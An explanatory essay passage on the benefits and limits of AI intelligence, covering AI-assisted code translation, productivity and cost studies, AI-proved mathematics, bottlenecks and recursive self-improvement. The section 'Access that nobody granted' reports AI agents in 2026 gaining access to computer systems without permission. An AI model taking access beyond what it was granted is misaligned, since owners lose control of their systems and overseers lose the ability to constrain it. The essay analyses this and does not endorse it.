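Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, as he described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). He estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do this by hand, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. With Claude it took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*.

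The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that four groups of 16 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of code into Rust in about two days. Each set of changes went through two reviews for faults. At first the new code would not compile, meaning the computer could not turn it into a working program. Claude fixed about 1,600 errors in roughly 12 hours.

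This is a gain in efficiency, because the aim was to have the same program as before. Assuming the small team was four engineers who each cost $200,000 a year, Claude did the work for about a fifth of the money and in a thirtieth of the time. But the year of work is Sumner's estimate, and he is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The program is easier for outsiders to check. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on millions of devices.

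Translating a program also suits AI unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one has to do and anyone can compare the two.

### More code than finished software

Most programmers have no finished original to work from. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for other developers to check.

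Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of this rise had causes other than AI. He and colleagues attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI when they compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month. Two other methods estimated an average effect since adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

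The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, although that measure misses many defects. The company placed no limit on AI use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than a typical case.

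Human review has become less detailed elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter and found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, even on changes that showed no sign of AI use.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed software further towards its users. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, it compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of developers who used all three kinds of tool: one that completes lines of code, one that works alongside the developer and one that works alone.

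| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The number of commits rose by 180%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, the stages that still depend on people. Someone has to check the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release, and AI has sped up this work much less than writing the code.

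How much a saving shrinks depends on how easily extra code can make up for scarce human effort. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if one input cannot replace the other at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort have equal weight, a stage's output at that elasticity is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

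Here X is the amount of incoming code and H is human effort, both set to 1 before AI arrives. If X doubles and H stays the same, output rises by only 21%. If that output feeds a second stage of the same kind, the second stage's output rises by 9%. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the increases would be only 26% and 10%.

Users may be another weak link. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. People may also want to spend only so much time on apps, in which case a successful new one mostly takes users from others. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable with only ten users.

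### The price of a finished task

AI also costs money to use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold but was still only about $19. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, each additional pull request cost about $61, not counting working time.

People who always use the best AI model can pay more each year even while the price of a given level of performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and did more reasoning.

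Researchers disagree about whether the price of a completed task is still falling. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, reports that it falls 13-fold each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, could not confirm any fall. Zhu found that the price per token, adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, although it stopped falling in the last seven months. A lower price per token may not make a task cheaper, because the model may need more tokens to finish it. For the price per task, the plausible results in one series ranged from a 46% yearly fall to a more than fourfold rise. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

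These findings are compatible because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu also had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. The data included 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's calculation, so Zhu says the data cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure. Tasks may be getting cheaper quickly for buyers who shop around and hardly at all for those who don't.

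The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that some recent progress comes with a lasting cost, because rewarding models for good answers during training helps mainly by teaching them to use longer reasoning, which users must pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given level of ability falls fast and that there is little data on this kind of training.

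Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. On tasks of the length that a model completes half the time, it finds that the AI costs about 3% as much as a person. But someone also has to check which attempts failed. Suppose a task takes $100 of a person's time, an AI attempt costs $3, checking it costs $20, and a person redoes every failure. The average cost is then $73, so the saving is 27% rather than 97%. Cheaper checking could reduce that cost by up to $20, compared with at most $3 for a cheaper model.

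### From forgotten papers to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best place to look for creative problem-solving because nobody knows the answer to an open problem in advance. Even there, a claimed solution may be less original than it seems. Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben* (2025) describes two such claims from November 2025, both about problems from the more than 1,000 that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had found existing solutions on the internet that mathematicians had overlooked. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 in six hours. Aristotle had found a proof itself, but of the easier of two versions of the problem, which arose because Erdős left an important condition out of two of his three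 papers on it.

Within a year, AI had gone far beyond easy versions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which Understanding AI counts as 706 significant results.

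Some of these results are more certain than others. The Navier–Stokes proof appears correct to mathematicians, but they have not fully checked it, according to HeadTopics' *Levent Alpoge claims Claude AI helped prove Riemann Hypothesis, pending verification*. Many of the 722 manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that a proof might come with AI's help in 2050.

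Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, rather than as a paper that people could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program at the heart of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. A day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that maintains its main mathematical library certified the proof using several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated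 the checks and found no errors.

A proof can be free of errors and still prove the wrong statement, as Aristotle's easier version of the Erdős problem shows. The reviewers therefore also confirmed that the statement in Alpöge's files matches the Riemann hypothesis. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge says his argument also proves a more general one. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, and no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

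Claude's part in the proof is harder to verify than the proof itself. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. For example, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested how long to make a chain of mathematical constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge works for Claude's maker, which had just gone public, so he has an interest in giving Claude credit. But he admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, so he probably didn't work out those parts himself.

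### Search and creativity

OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An agent here is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision.

AlphaEvolve, an earlier system, uses large-scale search. A language model writes many candidate solutions as computer code, the system keeps the best 10%, and the model uses these to write new ones. The cycle repeats tens of thousands of times. A team that included Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that the system mostly rediscovered the best known solutions but found better ones for some problems.

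Those better solutions count as creative problem-solving because they were new to AlphaEvolve. The Greenland kayak builders, and perhaps the birds that opened unfamiliar containers, also succeeded partly by trying many things, so it would be inconsistent to count their solutions as creative but not those of a machine that made more attempts.

Blind search could not have produced the proofs either. If a proof takes 20 steps, with 100 possible moves at each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences. Ten thousand agents each testing a billion sequences a second would need about two billion times the age of the universe to try them all. The search can succeed only if the model proposes promising moves far more often than chance would, and this is where its intelligence contributes. By contrast, GPT-5's literature search found useful answers that other people had already worked out, so the benefit was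 social learning.

Creative gains also depend on who learns the new method. A mathematician who proves a theorem usually understands why it is true and can use the idea again. Alpöge's proof gives people a reliable answer, but they don't yet have a method they can reuse. Asked in effect whether the computer's approval meant that he understood the proof, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, answered "Not yet" (HeadTopics, *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*). As with code, the AI produces work faster than people can understand it. The answer is still useful on its own, because mathematicians have proved many other results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

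Some of these gains may turn out to be time savings. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete 900-page draft of a proof he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers the draft credible. Conrad also criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof without fully understanding it. If Masullo's proof holds up, Claude's work would still be creative, but it would have given mathematicians a proof only months before they had one anyway.

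### Other people's ideas

Several of the most prominent results depended heavily on ideas from people. OpenAI has said that it took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that others were close to a solution. These rivals included Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had been working on it with AI tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ETV Bharat, Buckmaster said that OpenAI's proof followed the same route as theirs. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* traces that route back further, to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Some critics allege that OpenAI used unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies.

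A similar dispute arose over a discovery in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed anything from the decisive idea to a good summary of what the group already knew, and outsiders can't tell which without a record of the exchanges.

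The results are still useful, but this changes how to classify them. An AI that completes someone's half-finished idea combines social learning with creative problem-solving. Anthropic described an earlier result in much this way. In August 2026, it reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related result, and it presented this as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The claim that intelligence mainly brings efficiency and creative problem-solving leaves out social learning, which probably contributes to nearly everything models produce because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

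### Access that nobody granted

In 2026, AI agents also coordinated in large numbers and gained access to computer systems without permission. Neither result fits neatly under efficiency or creative problem-solving, because the access gave the agents power and the coordination brought a social benefit.

The agents gained control that they did not have before. One could argue that efficiency and creative problem-solving were serving another purpose here, since finding an unexpected way into a system is creative and dividing the work is efficient. But that describes only how the agents gained access, not the control they gained.

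It is less clear whether the control benefited the agents themselves. A person who gains power can usually use it for many purposes and wants to keep it. An agent may seek access only because it helps with the task at hand, and have no use for it afterward. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh warns against projecting human desires for status and dominance onto AI, because AI did not evolve under scarcity and competition as people did.

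The incidents show that capable agents can gain power without anyone intending it. They don't show that the agents valued power for its own sake, which is a reason not to assume that AI wants power. Access gained for a limited purpose can still be harmful, because the owner loses control of the system whether or not the agent wanted power.

### Intelligence, computing power and copies

All of these results came as AI systems were becoming more intelligent, but companies were also giving them more computing power, running more copies at once and learning how to use them better. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half the progress on a test of difficult science questions coincided with higher spending on running the models. A study by He and colleagues looked for jumps in output when better models appeared. It found apparent jumps, but also one just as large in August 2025, a month chosen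 as a check because no new model came out. The study's data therefore cannot separate the effect of better models from that of growing use.

Running many copies of a model could by itself explain some successes. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a computer can check the answers, then 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one solution. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed would need only 1,000 attempts for the same result. When an announcement reports only that a problem was solved, readers can't tell whether the solution came from a more capable model or from more attempts.

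We could learn how much intelligence contributed only if companies published their failures as well as their successes, along with the number of attempts and the computing power used. An independent group could then give an older and a newer model the same unsolved problems and the same budget. If the newer model solved more of them, its greater ability would be the likely reason. If the two did equally well, money and the number of attempts would explain more of the 2026 record than they seem to.

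## Limits on what still greater intelligence could add

Even if greater intelligence explains most of what AI achieved in 2026, each further increase might add less. Some apparent signs of diminishing returns are weak evidence. Chess win rates level off because they can't exceed 100%, and the test scores of top earners level off in Sweden but not in Finland or Norway. Stronger arguments give a reason why extra intelligence should stop helping, which may be that other work takes up most of the time, the future is too unpredictable, or the remaining problems are too hard. Some people also take the size of the human brain as a sign that the benefits run out near the human level.

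### Work other than thinking

Suppose a team needs 100 weeks to develop a new battery, with 30 spent on thinking and 70 on experiments, construction and permits. If the team could think ten times as fast, it would finish in 73 weeks, saving 27. Thinking even faster could save at most three more weeks, because the other work would still take 70. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

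*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), a Korea Times column by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which physicists designed at Los Alamos in New Mexico. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium. If the work at Los Alamos had cost nothing, the bomb would have been only 4% cheaper.

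Work that accounts for a small share of the cost can still be indispensable. Mukunda himself quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, telling Congress that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. Designing the plants also took a lot of thought, and a better design might have made them far cheaper. The project tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges but gave up and used other methods, including gaseous diffusion. Later centrifuges needed only about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion did. But engineers needed years of trials and stronger materials to make centrifuges work well, so greater intelligence alone might not have been enough in 1943.

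Better thinking can also reduce other work. Suppose the battery team chooses its experiments so well that the other 70 weeks shrink to 35. If its thinking also takes no time, the project goes about 2.9 times as fast. Even if the team still needs 30 weeks to think, it finishes in 65 weeks, sooner than the 70 weeks needed by a team that thinks infinitely fast but runs all the usual experiments. Bottlenecks therefore limit the efficiency gained from faster thinking much more than they limit the benefits of better judgement about which experiments to run, or of creative problem-solving such as inventing a quicker test.

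Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, which gains little by hiring more of them once it has run out of planes. He lists five things that can limit the benefits of intelligence:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells don't grow faster for a cleverer biologist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
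- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- Laws, habits and governments can hold up technologies that work. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computer needs to erase a bit.

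Amodei expects greater intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells, building better instruments or simplifying clinical trials. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, roughly a tenfold acceleration. To finish the battery project ten times as fast, the team would have to cut the 70 weeks of other work to ten, even if its thinking took no time. Amodei's forecast therefore depends mostly on how far intelligence can reduce the work that isn't thinking.

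A field can also advance faster if more teams work at once. Amodei thinks many discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Ten teams could complete ten projects in the time one team needs for one, but they would need ten times as many laboratories, animals and patients.

Amodei argues that biology needs more ingenuity, pointing out that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. But successful researchers also get more money and better equipment, which may explain some of their later successes. Amodei's best-known example of a delayed discovery is CRISPR, a set of DNA sequences that biologists noticed in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes. Much of that delay came before researchers showed, in 2007, that bacteria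 use the sequences to fight viruses. The editing tool followed about five years later. A cleverer biologist might have guessed the sequences' function sooner but would still have needed experiments to confirm it.

Some delays are especially hard to shorten. Directly testing whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years. Researchers could finish sooner if they found an early sign in the blood that predicted who would fall ill, but they would need at least one long study to show that the sign was reliable. Greater intelligence can therefore speed up the testing of later drugs more easily than the testing of the first.

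Mukunda argues that people apply intelligence first where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, so the problems that remain are those where intelligence helps less. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine than in software. But people can invent ways to get feedback faster. Mukunda recounts that the Wright brothers tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel instead of building and risking a full-size aircraft for each one.

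### Forecasting and steering

In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useful for ten days. If measurements became a thousand times as accurate, the errors would need about ten more doublings to grow as large, so the forecast would be useful for another 20 days. Measurements a million times as accurate would add only 40 days. A useful forecast for a day one year away would need measurements more than 10⁵³ times as accurate.

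Amodei gives the example of three bodies, such as stars, that pull on each other by gravity. He expects even an extremely powerful AI to predict their movements only slightly further ahead than people with computers can today. If so, there is a limit to how much greater intelligence can improve judgement in such cases, because choosing well depends on foreseeing the results of each option.

Some things that matter are more predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on 14 July next year, but it will probably be warmer than on 14 January, because July is warmer on average. Planners often need only averages like this.

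An agent that can keep correcting its course also needs much less foresight. Suppose a probe starts 1 kilometre off course and the error doubles every two days. Without correction, it will be about a billion kilometres off after 60 days. If its controllers bring the error back to 1 kilometre every two days, it will never be more than 2 kilometres off, and they only have to predict its path two days ahead.

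Mukunda attributes the Wright brothers' success partly to such corrections. Their better-funded rival Samuel Langley designed an aircraft to be stable without a pilot's help, and it fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights made bicycles, which stay upright only because the rider constantly corrects them, and they built an aircraft that a pilot could control the same way. Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to send a spacecraft past the Moon several times and on to a comet with very little fuel.

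Feedback is convincing evidence that agents can achieve distant goals in an unpredictable world, but weaker evidence that more intelligence would help, because feedback also makes up for a lack of intelligence. For example, a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. Greater intelligence helps most when corrections take a lot of time or resources, feedback is hard to interpret, or a mistake is irreversible.

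### Long-range strategy

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that unpredictability makes intelligence less useful for long-range strategy than for shorter tasks. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a chief executive can't test in advance a strategy for maximizing a company's value in ten years. The strategy's success also depends on many people who are hard to predict. A sophisticated forecaster can do much better than a simple rule of thumb on questions about the near future, but the two do equally badly on questions far enough ahead.

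Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people at engineering, programming and parts of science. But they expect a company run entirely by AI to have little advantage, if any, over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, because the second company also has AI for all the shorter tasks.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes scores from the Swedish military's nine-point intelligence test, on which doctors averaged 7.4, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7 and mayors 6.2. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But the several-traits effect described earlier would produce moderate scores among leaders even if more intelligence helped at every level. The scores also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

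One commenter on the essay replied that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, so showing that most fail is not enough. This is logically correct, but the AI would also have to recognise that strategy before trying it, which unpredictability makes difficult. Another commenter objected that scientists and engineers also pursue distant goals. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

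A better answer is that a company can succeed over ten years without a ten-year forecast. If its managers' decisions leave it 1% larger each quarter than its rival's decisions would have, it will be about 49% larger after 40 quarters. Barak and Edelman could reply that a human chief executive with AI advisers would make the same good decisions. The disagreement is then about whether people improve the decisions or only slow them down. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of a person and a program used to beat programs alone at chess, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since programs became much stronger, presumably because the human partner no longer contributed anything. Running a company is less game-like than chess, so the human partner might stay useful for longer.

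Barak and Edelman also think long-range strategy is harder to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only if it completes a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete about 60% of ten-step tasks but only 0.6% of 100-step tasks, so it will rarely get a reward to learn from on long tasks.

The same calculation shows how the returns to intelligence can increase. If the chance of a dead end at each step falls from 5% to 1%, the AI will complete 37% of 100-step tasks instead of 0.6%. A test of single steps would show only a small improvement, from 95% to 99%, but the AI could do work that was almost impossible before. This applies only where the failures come from the AI's own mistakes. If 5% of steps fail because a customer changes her mind or a machine breaks, better thinking may not prevent those failures.

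### Problems that get harder

Some problems take so much more work as they grow that no realistic increase in speed can keep up. Computer scientists call them intractable. If the courier had 20 stops instead of ten, her possible routes would grow from a few million to about 2.4 billion billion. Clever methods can find the shortest route without checking every route, but with a standard one, each extra stop still roughly doubles the work. A computer a thousand times as fast can therefore handle only about ten more stops in the same time.

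A more intelligent agent might find a fundamentally better method. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large problem of this kind quickly, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, superhuman AI could not do so either.

Real problems are often easier than the worst case, and intelligence helps most with finding shortcuts to solve them. In 2006, for example, researchers ruled out almost all the alternatives without checking them one by one, which let them prove that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip.

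People also rarely need the best possible answer. Simple methods usually find a delivery route within a few per cent of the shortest one. This makes intractability less of an obstacle, but it also leaves greater intelligence little to improve. If the courier's route is only 3% longer than necessary, even a perfect mind can save her only the excess.

Scientific progress may be getting harder too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but in the early 1970s each doubling needed less than an eighteenth of the researchers it needs today. If the number of researchers had stayed the same and progress were proportional to it, a doubling would now take about 36 years.

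The earlier working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) reports the same pattern for crop yields and treatments of cancer and heart disease. In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity, measured this way, has fallen by a factor of 41.

The decline depends partly on the choice of unit. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to expect steady percentage growth, since after 25 doublings chips were already more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add more than 30 million times as much density as the first did, with about 18 times as many researchers. Measured by density added, each researcher now achieves vastly more. The better measure depends on how people benefit. Doubling a phone's computing power may make it only slightly more useful, in which case percentages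 are the fairer guide.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms now produce more patents for a given amount of research. After they accounted for patents, the remaining growth had declined, which suggests that the problem lies outside research. But firms may have become more willing to patent minor ideas. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. Growth has sped up over the very long run, so people's improvement at finding ideas has usually been the stronger effect.

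These studies also measure the effect of adding more researchers of roughly the same ability, so they don't show what a much more capable researcher would add. A thousand average chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to the engine Leela, and adding more researchers may be just as poor a substitute for having better ones.

### AI that improves AI

If AI does AI research, each improvement also makes the researchers better, which could offset the growing difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong this feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

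In this feedback loop, more research makes training more efficient, so the same computing power produces a better model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that, over time, doubling research effort doubles this efficiency, because both seem to have grown about threefold a year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each point must then increase research effort by about 15%, so that the 4.5 points together roughly double it again.

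Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by about 9% for each point that models have gained. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. By this estimate, AI speeds up AI research, but further acceleration still depends on companies adding people and computing power.

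The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and coding is only part of research. A lower figure would put AI even further below the threshold. But an average can hide a rapid rise. If the increase per point had climbed steadily from 3% to 15% over those 16 points, the average would still be 9%, and AI would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

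In one simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. Real growth can't be infinite, so the simulation must fail at some point, but it can still show that feedback between research and the wider economy could overcome diminishing returns for a while.

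Bottlenecks could also slow this feedback. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding AI agents also adds repetition. This fits the earlier experiment in which most AI-generated research ideas were duplicates.

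Any acceleration may also be temporary. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model in which feedback can start to amplify itself before anyone notices, then stop when research becomes too difficult. It shows that productive research can bring rapid progress without self-amplifying feedback, so fast improvement in 2026 does not prove that such feedback has begun.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI capability would not show how much the extra capability was worth. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. AI could then become far better at improving its own training while medicine and other fields with slow or unclear feedback advanced much less.

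### Why human brains stopped growing

Human brains reached roughly their present size more than 100,000 years ago. If intelligence was the main reason for human success, one might expect natural selection to have kept enlarging the brain for as long as this brought any benefit. On this argument, the fact that brains stopped growing suggests that greater intelligence stops bringing benefits near the human level.

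Natural selection stops enlarging a brain when the extra harm equals the extra benefit, and the benefit may still be large at that point. Suppose each extra 100 grams of brain lets people raise 2% more surviving children, but also causes deaths from childbirth and hunger. These deaths reduce the number of surviving children by 1% for the first 100 grams, 2% for the second and 3% for the third. Selection will stop enlarging the brain after the second 100 grams, even though the third would bring the same 2% benefit as the first.

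A larger human brain would use more energy, make childbirth harder and require more years of childcare. People also have only a few decades to use what they have learned. AI avoids most of these constraints. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million human brains, and a company can copy a trained model in far less time than it takes to raise a child. AI has other limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity.

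Benefits to unrelated people also count for little in natural selection. Suppose a mutation makes a woman inventive but leaves her with 3% fewer surviving children, and her inventions help everyone in her band of 50, including her, to raise 1% more. The band gains far more than she loses, but she still ends up with 2% fewer, so the mutation tends to disappear. People can easily copy each other's inventions, a point central to the cultural niche theory, so evolution may have stopped well short of the intelligence that would have been best for the group.

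Returns also diminish in González-Forero and Gardner's model, which gives the original argument some support. But human-sized brains evolved in the model only when returns diminished slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that returns had run out.

Barak and Edelman make a related argument from history. They estimate that the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, although human brains have not improved. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more earlier work, not because he was cleverer. This is strong evidence that social learning and cooperation can bring enormous gains without greater individual intelligence. It is weaker evidence that greater intelligence would add little, because history includes no comparable society of more intelligent people. Chimpanzees could not have made the same progress even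 with Newton's books, so a society's gains from accumulated knowledge also depend on its members' intelligence.

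## Whether superhuman AI would gain benefits of a new kind

Bottlenecks and unpredictability may limit how much greater intelligence adds, but what kinds of benefits it would add is a separate question. The usual list of benefits, from efficiency to power, comes from observing animals, people and existing AI systems. A mind far above the human level might gain more of these benefits, or something that no animal or person has ever had.

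### Faster, more numerous and better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms that a mind far more capable than ours could take. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do mental work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary tasks.

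Speed mainly brings efficiency, but enough of it would also bring new solutions. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom, who imagines a copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of work, though a one-day experiment would feel like 27 years of waiting. At a million times human speed, the copy could do about 900 years of thinking in an eight-hour day. That is longer than anyone lives, so it could solve problems that no person could finish alone.

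Adding more minds helps most when a job splits into parts they can do at the same time. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. People in a group also have to explain things to each other. One commenter on the summary claims that important discoveries per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000 because scientists can't keep up with one another's work. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene, replied that researchers had already done the easy experiments.

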